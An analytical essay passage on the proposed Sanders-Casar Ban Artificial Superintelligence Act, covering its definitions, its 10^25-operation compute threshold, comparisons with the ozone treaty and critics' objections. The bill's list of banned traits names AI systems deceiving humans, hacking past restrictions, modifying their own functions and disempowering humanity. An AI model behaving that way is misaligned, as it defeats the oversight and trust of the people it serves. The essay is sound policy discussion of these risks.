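The bill's prohibitions apply even if no harm has occurred. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These precursors are abilities, unlike the precursor events that refineries count. The first, as quoted in Reason, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include hacking into computers despite restrictions, helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

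The sponsors pointed to damage to win attention but wrote a bill that limits its causes, much as the ozone treaty limited chemicals rather than the size of the hole. The treaty set its limits in tonnes, but most of the traits the bill would ban have no unit of measurement. Almost any chatbot can produce a false statement that deceives somebody, so an inspector would need to know how often and how seriously a system deceives people before deciding whether it had the banned trait.

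The bill does contain one clear number, a threshold of 10^25 training operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would pause work on systems at or above this threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 50 times as many operations. Like tonnes of emissions, operations can be attributed to a specific company, and an official could check the total against records of chips and electricity.

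A fixed compute limit becomes less strict as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could use 10^25 operations to build a model that would have needed eight times as many two years earlier. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, but governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit to hold capability steady.

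Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. He also notes that, by the sponsors' own description, current models can already hack into computers and automate AI research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The first objection would apply equally to the limits on CFCs and warheads, which apply whether or not a particular tonne or weapon has hurt anyone. The second is harder to answer for anyone who wants to use the traits as an early warning, because systems already have some of them. The sponsors might reply that they intend to stop such systems, not only to be warned about them.

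Some commentators support only part of the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

In November, Casar proposed a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress a day before he first posted on social media calling for such a ban, though the estimate may not have prompted him. A court applying the current bill might have to decide whether doubling the rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research.
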